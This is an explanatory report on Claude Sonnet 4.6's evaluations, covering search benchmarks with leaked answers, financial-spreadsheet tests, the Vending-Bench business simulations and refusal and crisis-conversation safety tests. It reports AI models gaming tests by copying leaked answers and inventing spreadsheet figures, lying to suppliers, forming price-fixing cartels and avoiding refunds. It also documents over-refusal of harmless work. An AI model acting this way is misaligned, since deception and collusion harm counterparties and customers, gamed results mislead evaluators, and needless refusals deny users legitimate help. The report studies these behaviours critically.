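Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic wrongly calls Sonnet 4.6 state of the art on BrowseComp. In its card for Opus 4.6, the larger model, Anthropic reports 83.7% with one agent and 86.6% with several. Sonnet 4.6 with several agents scored slightly below Opus 4.6 with one.

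On DeepSearchQA, which has 900 tasks in 17 fields, Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.2% alone and 91.1% with several agents. Anthropic calls this state of the art too. The comparison with other companies' models isn't quite fair, because Kaggle, an independent platform, ran the GPT and Gemini models, while Anthropic ran its own models with compaction and up to 10 million tokens. Given how much a higher token limit helped on BrowseComp, Anthropic's set-up may explain part of Sonnet 4.6's lead.

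### The leaked answers

A model that searches the open web can find a BrowseComp question published with its answer and copy the answer without doing the research. Anthropic checks for this, but its original check missed some cases, which led to the correction of 6 March 2026.

For the best run with one agent, Anthropic marked nine more answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. For the run with several agents, it found 11 suspect answers, blocked the leaks and repeated those questions. Five answers were still correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. (The two scores imply a loss of seven answers, not six, so there may be a small error somewhere.)

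The second method is fairer, because a model that found a leak might have solved the question without it. If the same share of the nine answers had stayed correct on a rerun, the single-agent score would have been about 74.3%. With either method, the correction is smaller than the score's standard error of about 1.2 points and doesn't change how Sonnet 4.6 compares with Opus 4.6, which lost 0.24 points in both set-ups. But Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent run, so the scores at 1 and 3 million tokens may still include leaked answers.

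Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, has the same problem when the model can search. Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.0% with tools, up from 33.2% without, and its gap to Opus 4.6 narrowed from 6.8 points to 4.0. Anthropic blocked a list of websites for this test, had Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript for signs of a leak, and then checked the flagged cases by hand.

These precautions work only against leaks that someone has recognised, and the BrowseComp correction shows that a first check can miss some. People also keep publishing about well-known tests, so a model tested a year later may find more leaked answers to the same 1,266 questions than Sonnet 4.6 did. A higher score would not necessarily mean the later model is better at research.

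## Office and financial work, and Claude in Excel

With the release, Anthropic also extended Claude in Excel, an add-in that puts the model in a sidebar next to an open spreadsheet. From 17 February 2026, the add-in could use MCP connectors to fetch figures from outside services, and users could choose Sonnet 4.6 instead of Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at research on company filings, but it often made mistakes when building a complete financial model.

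### What the add-in does

The add-in began in October 2025 as a trial for 1,000 users on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*. Anthropic later opened the beta to everyone on those plans and to Pro subscribers.

Users can ask the model to explain a formula, find the cause of an error, change an assumption, fill in a template or build a new spreadsheet. Its answers link to the cells they refer to. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Excel*, the add-in highlights every cell it changes and warns users before overwriting data. It can't write macros or use Excel's data tables, which show how a result changes as one or two inputs vary.

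The new connectors included ones for S&P Global, LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group), Daloopa, PitchBook, Moody's and FactSet. LSEG supplies market data such as bond prices and exchange rates, and Moody's supplies credit ratings. Some of these connectors had worked in Claude's own apps since July 2025. Users who had already set them up there didn't have to do so again for Excel.

### From a request to a filled cell

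Suppose an analyst has a template for valuing a company and wants to fill in the company's recent revenue. The analyst needs a Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise plan and has to install the add-in from Microsoft's marketplace, unless the employer's IT department has already done so. The analyst then connects a data service, in this case Daloopa, and logs in to it.

A Claude plan doesn't include the data. LSEG, for instance, requires credentials that give Claude access only to data the customer is entitled to use. When Anthropic added more financial connectors in May, it offered them to "joint customers", meaning people who pay both Anthropic and the data provider. Employees who use Claude through their company's cloud provider may not have connectors, according to Anthropic's *Connectors and Skills*.

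The analyst then types: "Fill in revenue for 2023 to 2025 from Daloopa, and forecast 2026 at the average growth rate." The model reads the template and queries Daloopa for the figures. The query passes through one of Anthropic's servers, and the reply enters the model's context window. The model writes $400 million, $440 million and $484 million into three cells. It calculates the average growth rate, 10%, in a fourth cell and enters a formula in a fifth that multiplies the 2025 revenue by 1.10, which gives $532.4 million.

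The model can make mistakes at each of these steps. It may request financial-year figures when the template uses calendar years, or enter millions where the template uses thousands. It may also type "532.4" into the last cell instead of a formula. The sheet would look correct, but if the analyst later lowered the growth rate to 5%, the forecast would stay at $532.4 million instead of falling to $508.2 million.

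Small mistakes can have large effects on a valuation. One common method values a company's future cash flows as

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate),

where the discount rate reflects how much less future money is worth than money today. With a cash flow of $100 million and 2% growth, the company is worth $1,667 million at a discount rate of 8%, but only $1,429 million at 9%.

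The add-in asks for confirmation before it uses Excel functions that fetch outside data, open files or run commands. This helps protect against hidden instructions in a spreadsheet, though Anthropic still tells users to use the add-in only with trusted files. These confirmations don't catch plausible but wrong numbers, so the analyst has to check the highlighted cells against the source. A service like Daloopa makes this easier by linking each figure to the original filing.

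### Research on company filings

The best evidence on financial research comes from *Finance Agent v1.1*, a test from the AI testing company Vals AI. It has 537 questions about the reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Vals AI bases the scores on 337 of the questions, which it keeps secret. The model can search the SEC's database and the web, and another AI model judges its answers.

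One example question is how Netflix's share repurchases changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. To answer it, the model has to find two annual reports, add up three monthly figures from each and compare the totals. The correct answer is a fall of 79%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827.

Sonnet 4.6's score of 63.3% at max effort put it about 11 questions ahead of Opus 4.6, which had 60.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 58.5%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so Sonnet's lead over Opus may be chance. But the mid-priced model was at least close to the flagship, and the result is fairly trustworthy because Vals AI ran the test itself on secret questions. (Sonnet 4.5 had scored 55.3% in October 2025, but Vals AI has since revised the questions and the grading.)

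Sonnet 4.6 still got more than a third of the questions in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* wrong, and it did worse on the harder second version, which gives no credit to an answer that misses any fact or figure marked as essential. It scored 51.0% on that version, and Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, scored 51.5%. Sonnet cost $2.41 per question and Opus $4.03, so Sonnet did offer a 40% saving here. A small reservation is that Sonnet 4.6 is one of the three AI judges and may favour its own answers.

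### Building complete financial models

In finance, a "model" is a spreadsheet that calculates, for example, what a company is worth or whether a takeover would pay off. Building one is harder than looking up figures because each calculation depends on earlier ones.

Anthropic tests financial work with Real-World Finance, an internal set of about 50 tasks from investment banking, private equity, hedge funds and corporate finance. About 80% of the tasks require the model to produce a spreadsheet, and the others require a slide deck or a Word document. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.5 and lower than Opus 4.6.

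Anthropic wrote the tasks, ran the test and sells the models, and it acknowledges that nobody outside the company has validated the results. It also notes that the test grades a single attempt, whereas most analysts work with the model in several rounds. The add-in may therefore be more useful in practice than its scores suggest, although time spent on corrections reduces that benefit. Anthropic adds that the add-in's output may need human review before use, particularly when the stakes are high.

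Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* provides an independent check. Each task would take an expert at least five hours. The model does each task twice, once by filling in a template and once by building the workbook from scratch. The results don't include Opus 4.6, so the table uses Opus 4.7 for comparison.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 60.2% | 63.7% | 75.7% |
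| Filling in a template | 55.2% | 60.4% | 80.9% |
| Building from scratch | 64.8% | 67.0% | 70.5% |
| From scratch: checks of formulas | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| From scratch: checks of numbers | 58% | 60% | 65% |
| Summaries of company data | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| Valuations from future cash flows | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Sonnet 4.6 passed far more checks of formulas than of numbers. Vals AI explains that a formula can refer to the right cells and still give the wrong result if one of those cells is wrong. This also helps explain why Sonnet 4.6 did much better at summarising data than at valuing companies. A mistake in a summary usually affects only one part, but a mistake in a valuation carries through to the final value. An analyst with a task like the one above had good reason to choose Opus in the add-in's menu, or to check Sonnet's work carefully.

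Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 54 minutes per task and cost $7.23, compared with $12.76 for Opus 4.7. Even with an hour of checking, that costs far less than five hours of an expert's time, if the expert can repair the result.

In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked finance professionals to grade financial models built by other professionals and by AI agents. The experts scored 77.2% on average, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 61.8%. Opus took about 43 minutes per task, while the experts took 18 hours. But the graders thought six of Opus's ten spreadsheets would take longer to fix than to rebuild, compared with one of the experts' ten.

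The professional graders didn't assess Sonnet 4.6. It scored 84.0% on the full set of 25 tasks, but with itself as the judge, and Krumdick and colleagues found signs that its scoring was biased towards its own work. It also scored other models too high, giving Opus 4.6 83.0%, 21 points more than the professionals did, though they graded fewer tasks. Sonnet 4.6's real score was probably far below 84%.

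The mistakes the professionals found are a useful checklist for reviewing such a spreadsheet. The agents typed in fixed values instead of formulas, linked forecasts to the wrong periods and sometimes invented figures to make a balance sheet balance. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate an Excel data table, which Claude in Excel doesn't support either. These agents ran on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but Sonnet 4.6 probably makes similar mistakes.

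### Reading company documents

Much office work starts with finding facts in long documents. Databricks, one of the customers quoted in Anthropic's launch post, praised Sonnet 4.6's ability to do this based on OfficeQA, a test Databricks created.

OfficeQA has 246 questions about nearly 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins from more than eight decades. Härtfelder's *Confronting Reality* reports that an agent using Opus 4.5 solved 37.4% of them. Better processing of the PDFs helped, but Databricks' launch post, *Introducing OfficeQA*, states that every system it tried still scored below 70%. That statement doesn't include individual scores. Sonnet 4.6 could match Opus 4.6 on OfficeQA and still get many of the answers wrong.

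Box, which stores documents for companies and offers AI models to search them, reported in *Enhanced reasoning for Agents* that Sonnet 4.6 scored 77% on difficult questions, 15 percentage points more than Sonnet 4.5. When the models had to extract data that required a calculation, Sonnet 4.6 was right 89% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 62%. In one task, the models had to summarise how students had done in a teaching programme and recommend whether to continue it. Sonnet 4.5 miscounted the students who had passed and gave the wrong recommendation, while Sonnet 4.6 got both right.

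Box sells access to Sonnet 4.6 as part of its product and doesn't say how many tasks it tested, so its figures are weaker evidence than those of Vals AI. Box's earlier *From raw data to insight* reported only 68% for Opus 4.6, but it probably used different tasks, so the figures can't show how Sonnet 4.6 compares with Opus 4.6. An improvement over Sonnet 4.5 is still plausible, since Sonnet 4.6 also far outperformed it on GDPval-AA, the independent test of office tasks.

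### The add-in since February

None of these tests used Claude in Excel. Vals AI and Krumdick and colleagues gave the models a command line and other tools that let them write a whole workbook in code. In the add-in, the user can correct the model after each step, but the model can use fewer of Excel's features.

The testimonials Anthropic has published are positive but not very informative. In *Agents for financial services*, one investment firm praises the add-in for automating complex analysis with little prompting, and another says its analysts use it to build and update their models. Neither firm gives figures, and the only testimonial that names a model refers to Opus 4.6.

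The add-in, now called Claude for Excel, has since become part of a larger set. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Claude Now Connects Microsoft Excel, PowerPoint Workflows* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic let it share context with the PowerPoint add-in. By May the Excel, PowerPoint and Word add-ins were out of beta, and Anthropic released ten ready-made agents for jobs such as closing the books at month's end. A single conversation can now also include the user's Outlook inbox.

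According to Anthropic's current documentation, Enterprise customers can now stop Claude from working with files that carry certain confidentiality labels, and can retrieve records of Excel sessions through a compliance interface. The add-in also keeps chat history between sessions, which it didn't do in February, although some Windows users lost theirs after Microsoft's September and October updates.

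The add-in still doesn't support macros or data tables, and Anthropic still advises against sending its work to clients without human review.

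## Planning over a simulated year of business

Most tests of office work end when the model hands in a file, but Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of business, so a bad decision in spring can still cost money in autumn. Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents run businesses, developed the test. Sonnet 4.6 earned nearly as much as Opus 4.6 and cost much less to run, but it also lied to suppliers and started price-fixing schemes.

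### How the simulation works

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the game ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

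Each of these jobs is easy, but the simulated world is unreliable. Some suppliers ask for unreasonable prices or try to trick the model, so it has to negotiate or find other suppliers. Deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model can take notes and set reminders, which it needs because a year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

(Andon Labs also puts the average output at 60 to 100 million tokens per run. That probably includes input, because 60 million output tokens would cost $900 on Sonnet 4.6, more than three times what one of its runs cost.)

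The test is difficult because a model must keep making sensible decisions for that long. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the first version of the test, reported that every model had some runs that went wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

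### What Sonnet 4.6 earned

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Sonnet 4.6 finished with an average of $7,204 at max effort and $6,625 at high effort, compared with $8,018 for Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had ended its year with about $5,478, according to Inc.

Andon Labs averages five runs per model. It gives Opus 4.6 a spread of ±$1,367 without defining the figure. If this is the standard deviation of the five runs, and Sonnet's runs varied as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

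$1,367 × √(2/5) ≈ $865.

Sonnet trailed Opus by only $813, too little to show that Opus was better at running the business. If ±$1,367 is a standard error, the comparison is even less certain. The $579 difference between Sonnet's two effort levels could also easily be due to chance.

The difference in cost is much clearer. Anthropic reports that an average run cost $265 on Sonnet at max effort and $682 on Opus, which means Sonnet used roughly a third fewer tokens.

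The score doesn't include the cost of running the model. With that cost and the starting money subtracted, Sonnet would have made about $6,440 and Opus about $6,840. Opus would have been worth its higher price if the money had been real, but five runs are too few to confirm a difference of about $400.

Both models fell far short of the best possible result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Sonnet 4.6 reached 11% of that. A real shopkeeper playing for the first time might do much worse than this estimate.

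### Ten months of spending, then a turn to profit

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so one model's price cut can quickly take sales from another.

In the first ten simulated months, Sonnet 4.6 spent significantly more on capacity than its competitors. It then switched sharply to making a profit and finished well ahead, which Anthropic attributes partly to the timing of the switch. Anthropic doesn't explain what "capacity" means, but each model has one machine, so the spending was probably mostly on stock.

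The timing matters because only money in the bank counts at the end. Suppose $100 buys stock that will sell for $180 over 60 days. On day 300, this purchase makes a profit of $80. On day 350, there is time to sell only a quarter of the stock, for $45, so the same purchase loses $55. A good player invests while there is time to earn the money back, then stops buying and sells what is left.

Sonnet 4.6 did roughly that. Its change of course after ten months suggests that it took the end date into account, because a model that only reacted to last week's sales would have had no reason to change then.

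The result doesn't show that Sonnet planned the turn from the beginning. The balance would look much the same if the model had overspent for ten months and then noticed the deadline. Its notes could settle this, since they would probably mention a planned turn long before it happened, but Anthropic doesn't quote any. Anthropic also doesn't say how many games the result covers. If there was only one, Sonnet may have been lucky or had weak opponents, and other rivals might have defeated the same strategy by undercutting Sonnet's prices while it was short of cash.

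Andon Labs has been more cautious about its own small samples. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a later and more capable Anthropic model, started every price cartel in five Arena games. The company found this striking but ran 24 more games to make what it called "(slightly) stronger" claims.

Anthropic presented the Arena result as an example of how the million-token context window can improve planning. The connection is doubtful because Vending-Bench 2 has its own system for managing context. A full year also takes far more than a million tokens, so the model has to work from notes and summaries even with that window.

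Longer reasoning can even make this harder. Opus 4.8 did much better at high effort than at max, where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and the system had to compact its context more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects it lost more information as a result. Sonnet 4.6 apparently didn't have this problem, since its average was higher at max effort.

### Lies to suppliers and price-fixing

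Some of Sonnet 4.6's earnings may have come from dishonesty. Andon Labs told Anthropic that the model was about as aggressive in business as Opus 4.6. It lied to suppliers and in some cases initiated price-fixing, but it did not show Opus 4.6's most extreme behaviour, such as lying to customers about refunds.

Anthropic gives no counts or transcripts for Sonnet 4.6, but the reports on Opus 4.6 show what Andon Labs was comparing it with. Opus told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had also bought from competitors. The lie got it a 40% discount, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. Opus also invented competitors' prices in negotiations.

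In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. It saved money by not paying refunds and listed "refund avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year.

Sonnet 4.5 had been far less aggressive. Andon Labs quotes its reasoning during one run: "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." The change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 went in the opposite direction from most of Anthropic's safety results. Anthropic calls the assessment a valuable source of evidence because its own testing of long-running competition between agents is still limited. Anthropic's much broader behavioural audit found little misconduct, but it does not replace this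 assessment.

### Does the instruction excuse it?

The most lenient interpretation is that Sonnet 4.6 was playing a game as instructed. The system prompt told the model that it would be judged solely on its bank balance, and Anthropic quotes an instruction to "do what it takes to maximize profits". Some of the simulated suppliers also cheat. People don't usually call a poker player dishonest for bluffing, and no real customer pays more because of a simulated cartel.

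Models sometimes reason this way themselves. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because, it wrote, "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Anthropic adds that aggressive behaviour may be necessary to do well on the test.

But the rules of poker allow bluffing, while an instruction to maximise profits doesn't normally include permission to break the law. A company could easily tell a purchasing agent to do whatever it takes to get the lowest price without meaning that it should invent quotes. Fable 5 itself called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered it again under the name "market stabilization".

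Although the instruction can explain why Sonnet 4.6 lied more here than in an ordinary conversation, it can't easily explain why Sonnet 4.6 was so much more aggressive than Sonnet 4.5 on the same kind of task. The model had changed, perhaps because its training rewarded results more strongly. That makes it more convincing to interpret the behavior harshly, as a sign that Sonnet 4.6 was more willing than its predecessor to deceive people who stood in the way when it had a single goal and little supervision.

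Some evidence suggests that models can also behave badly under such a goal outside a simulation. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Neither result is about Sonnet 4.6, but both weaken the argument that such conduct occurs only because a model knows nobody will get hurt.

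A direct test would be to rerun Sonnet 4.6 with an added sentence in the prompt forbidding lies and price-fixing, but Anthropic reports no such run. The sentence might well help, since the model largely followed an instruction against unapproved workarounds when operating a computer. A company that lets Sonnet 4.6 negotiate should include that sentence and compare any prices it quotes to suppliers with the offers the model has received.

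### Later models

Andon Labs has since tested many newer models. The table gives average final balances from the solo version, but its conduct column also covers the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Cost per run | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 | $265 | Lied to suppliers, sometimes initiated price-fixing |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $682 | The same, and lied to customers about refunds |
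| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not stated | Invented quotes, proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but joined no cartels |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | Never lied |

Most of the later figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The report counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

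GPT-6 Astra finished with the highest balance without ever lying, and it earned more than twice as much as Sonnet 4.6. This counts against Anthropic's suggestion that aggression may be necessary. Andon Labs attributes high scores mainly to working steadily throughout the year and finding goods at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by switching to a better supplier.

Honesty alone doesn't improve results. Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' deception in Opus 4.8, though it still took part in price-fixing, less often than they had. It earned much less than the previous Opus and Sonnet models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its vending machine mostly empty.

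The models' conduct has not improved steadily either. In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors and paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. Opus 5.5 then considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But it also multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old one had charged those lower amounts.

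Sonnet 4.6's Vending-Bench 2 score has held up better than most of its February results. In September, before Andon Labs added the newest models, it was $139 short of the top ten. Its balance was well above the $5,422 of Fable 5.1, a far more capable model in general. The benchmark evidently measures something narrower than overall ability.

Results from the simulation may not fully carry over to a real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest current models each started five real companies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company had $1,000, a bank account and a website, and that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds.

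All 15 companies lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales across its five companies, one of which offered same-day funeral programmes, but lost an average of about $203 per company. Three days is very little time to build a business, and these companies also had to find their own customers, while in the simulation customers come to the machine.

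## Refusals, crisis conversations and political balance

Sonnet 4.6 lied to simulated suppliers when profit was its only goal, but it rarely helped users who openly asked for something harmful, and it did so less often than Sonnet 4.5. A model also has to answer harmless requests to be useful, and Sonnet 4.6 refused some kinds of these more often than Sonnet 4.5 did.

### The two errors

Suppose one person asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and another asks which houseplants are poisonous to dogs. A model that reacts to the word "poison" will refuse both, and one that never reacts to it will help both. Making a model more suspicious would only reduce harmful answers by causing more needless refusals, so to avoid both errors it has to get better at telling such requests apart.

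Anthropic tests this with single messages on 15 sensitive topics in seven languages. In a harder version, in English only, it disguises the harmful requests and gives the harmless ones elaborate justifications or academic framing. For example, the owner of the houseplants might say the question is for a thesis in veterinary medicine.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
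| Harmful requests: safe answers | 99.38% | 99.63% | 97.89% |
| Simple harmless requests: refusals | 0.41% | 0.66% | 0.08% |
| Disguised harmful requests: safe answers | 99.40% | 99.18% | 98.40% |
| Harmless requests with elaborate framing: refusals | 0.18% | 0.04% | 8.50% |

Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 0.62% of plainly harmful requests, down from 2.11% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusal rate for simple harmless requests rose from 0.08% to 0.41%, but for harmless requests with elaborate framing it fell from 8.5% to 0.18%. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse requests that came with a long justification, whereas Sonnet 4.6 judges the underlying request. People who ask short, plain questions may therefore have met slightly more refusals after the switch, especially in Hindi, where the rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.21% in English.

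When Anthropic retested Sonnet 4.6 in June on an updated set, it also measured the effect of the claude.ai system prompt. With the prompt, safe answers to harmful requests rose from 97.71% to 98.29%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 0.40% to 0.99%. The two changes are almost the same size, but harmless requests are far more common. If one sensitive request in 100 were harmful, the system prompt would cause about 100 unnecessary refusals for every unsafe answer it prevented. That may still be worthwhile if the unsafe answer could do serious damage.

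In longer conversations, Anthropic found no clear difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 in most areas, but Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse on biological weapons and on tracking and surveillance. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 gave general information about genetics after the user relabelled the request as "general molecular biology". Sonnet 4.5 had refused that request. Anthropic considered the information too general to enable harm.

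### Malicious requests in Claude Code

In security work, it is particularly hard to refuse malicious requests without also refusing legitimate ones, because the same scan can help someone fix a weakness or exploit it. Anthropic gave the models malicious requests, such as writing malware, and legitimate but sensitive ones, such as testing a system for vulnerabilities. It then repeated the test with the Claude Code system prompt, some additional instructions, and a reminder to consider whether each file the model reads is malicious.

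| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 79.3% | 83.2% | 63.1% |
| The same, with added instructions | 99.4% | 99.6% | 95.1% |
| Success on legitimate requests | 88.5% | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| The same, with added instructions | 91.8% | 95.6% | 98.2% |

The refusal rates with added instructions are all consistent with a test of 490 attempts per model. If that is right, Sonnet 4.6 complied with a malicious request three times and Sonnet 4.5 did so 24 times. Unlike the claude.ai prompt, these instructions reduced both types of error.

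Even with them, however, Sonnet 4.6 failed 8.2% of the legitimate requests, more than four times as many as Sonnet 4.5. It did worst at finding vulnerabilities, so a security team had good reason to stay with Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet 4.6 also refused all 150 requests in an older test of malicious coding. But Opus 4.5 and the small Haiku 4.5 did too, so that test is probably too easy to tell the models apart. (On malicious computer tasks, Sonnet 4.6's near-perfect score did not survive a retest.)

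The 79.3% figure matters most to companies that build their own coding agents, because they have to write the protective instructions themselves. This is still true of newer models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists a refusal rate of 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5 without extra safeguards.

### What independent researchers found

Refusal rates in particular fields can be much higher than Anthropic's averages. *Non-Functional Requirements to Hyperparameter Translation for Quantum Software via LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can turn a project's requirements into software settings. Of its 540 invented cases, 50 had hazardous-sounding themes, such as volcanic aerosols or the design of antiviral molecules. Sonnet 4.6 produced no usable answer in 13 of those 50. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each passed 12 of the same 13.

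The study attributes the failures to refusals. Its records show only the word "Failed", so this is an inference, but a convincing one because all 13 failures came from the hazardous-sounding themes. Without them, the model's overall score would rise only from 65.4% to 67.0%. But losing a quarter of the answers would be a serious problem for a climate or drug researcher.

Refusing is sometimes the right answer. *HireWatch* (2026) tests whether models comply with US employment law under pressure, for example when a company memo sets an unlawful policy. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes declined, explaining that the policy would violate federal law, and sometimes followed it, so an employer can't count on the model to catch an unlawful policy. At low effort, 10 of 100 trials produced no selection of candidates, and at least some of these were explicit refusals.

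Later Claude models still refuse tasks unnecessarily. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests how well models screen biological sequences for danger, Sonnet 5 refused to process 37 of 100 harmless items and 57 of 100 items standing in for toxins, even though the task was to recognise the toxins. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items and Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. Nearly all of these refusals cited restrictions on cyber content, so they probably came from the filters Anthropic runs alongside its newer models rather than from the models themselves.

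### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

Someone who says they are thinking about suicide needs a reply that takes them seriously and helps them reach other people who can support them, not a refusal.

At launch, Sonnet 4.6 appeared to handle conversations about suicide and self-harm very well. Anthropic reported appropriate behaviour in 98% of its simulated conversations, compared with 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 82% for Opus 4.6. The scores and their margins of error are consistent with a test of 50 conversations, in which Sonnet 4.6 would have failed once and Sonnet 4.5 eleven times.

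But when Anthropic's experts read the transcripts, they found problems the automatic grader had not looked for. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes referred users to crisis services late or not at all, and suggested itself as an alternative to a helpline. It also asked for details of injuries without a clinical reason and affirmed users' fears about seeking help. A sympathetic reply that agrees with someone's fear of being judged by a helpline can make it harder for them to call. The experts also saw good behaviour, such as asking directly about immediate danger and being open about being an AI.

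Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before the release. The new prompt told the model to offer crisis resources without delay, not to validate reluctance to seek professional help, and to avoid repeating users' feelings back to them in ways that could intensify those feelings. In further tests, the problems fell to about the level of the older Sonnet 4.5. Claude.ai also shows a banner with local crisis services when it detects a crisis conversation.

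This matters for a free default model because most people who use it never chose it. Someone who had confided in Claude the week before would have had no reason to expect the new model to respond differently. Free users of claude.ai got the new instructions and the banner. People who used Sonnet 4.6 through another company's app had only the protections that company had added, if any, and may not have known which model they were talking to.

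### What the 98% left out

Anthropic later revised its automatic graders. According to *Section 8* of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the new graders check for the problems found in Sonnet 4.6, including missing referrals. Opus 4.6's score fell from 82% to 64%. In June, Anthropic scored Sonnet 4.6 at 74% on the API and 82% with the claude.ai system prompt.

The same model had scored 98% in February. The stricter graders may not explain the whole drop, because the test conversations may have changed too. Still, the February score was clearly too high. The benefit of the system prompt is also uncertain, because both June scores have margins of error of eight or nine points.

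Automatic grading can work if clinicians decide what to look for. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 718 test conversations and revised a list of criteria for each. A panel of three AI models agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other. The study also found the same kind of gap Anthropic's experts had noticed. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified.

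High agreement can be misleading, however. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with simulated teenagers, Sonnet 5.5 matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of 612 judgements. Most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 about how well the chatbot had responded, agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

A grader can also give a reply too much credit for including a helpline number. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Models increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in one reply, such as encouraging the user to seek support while helping to write a farewell note.

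### Crisis tests of other Claude models

Independent tests of the models before and after Sonnet 4.6 give some idea of how it might have compared. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that Sonnet 4.5 came first among six major models in a test by the company Mpathic, which used 300 role plays designed by clinicians, each 10 to 15 turns long. Matching Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have been a reasonable standard for Sonnet 4.6, even though the older model scored only 78% in Anthropic's test.

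*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September, including Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at the start, but after the user had declined, Sonnet 5 urged outside help in only 20.4% of its replies and Sonnet 5.5 in 12.2%, though both asked about the user's safety in more than 97%.

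This resembles the missing referrals in Sonnet 4.6, but more persistence is not necessarily better. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help, yet rarely asked whether the user was safe. Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be. They suggest asking what keeps the person from seeking help, which the chatbots rarely did. The study used no system prompts, so the claude.ai app may do better.

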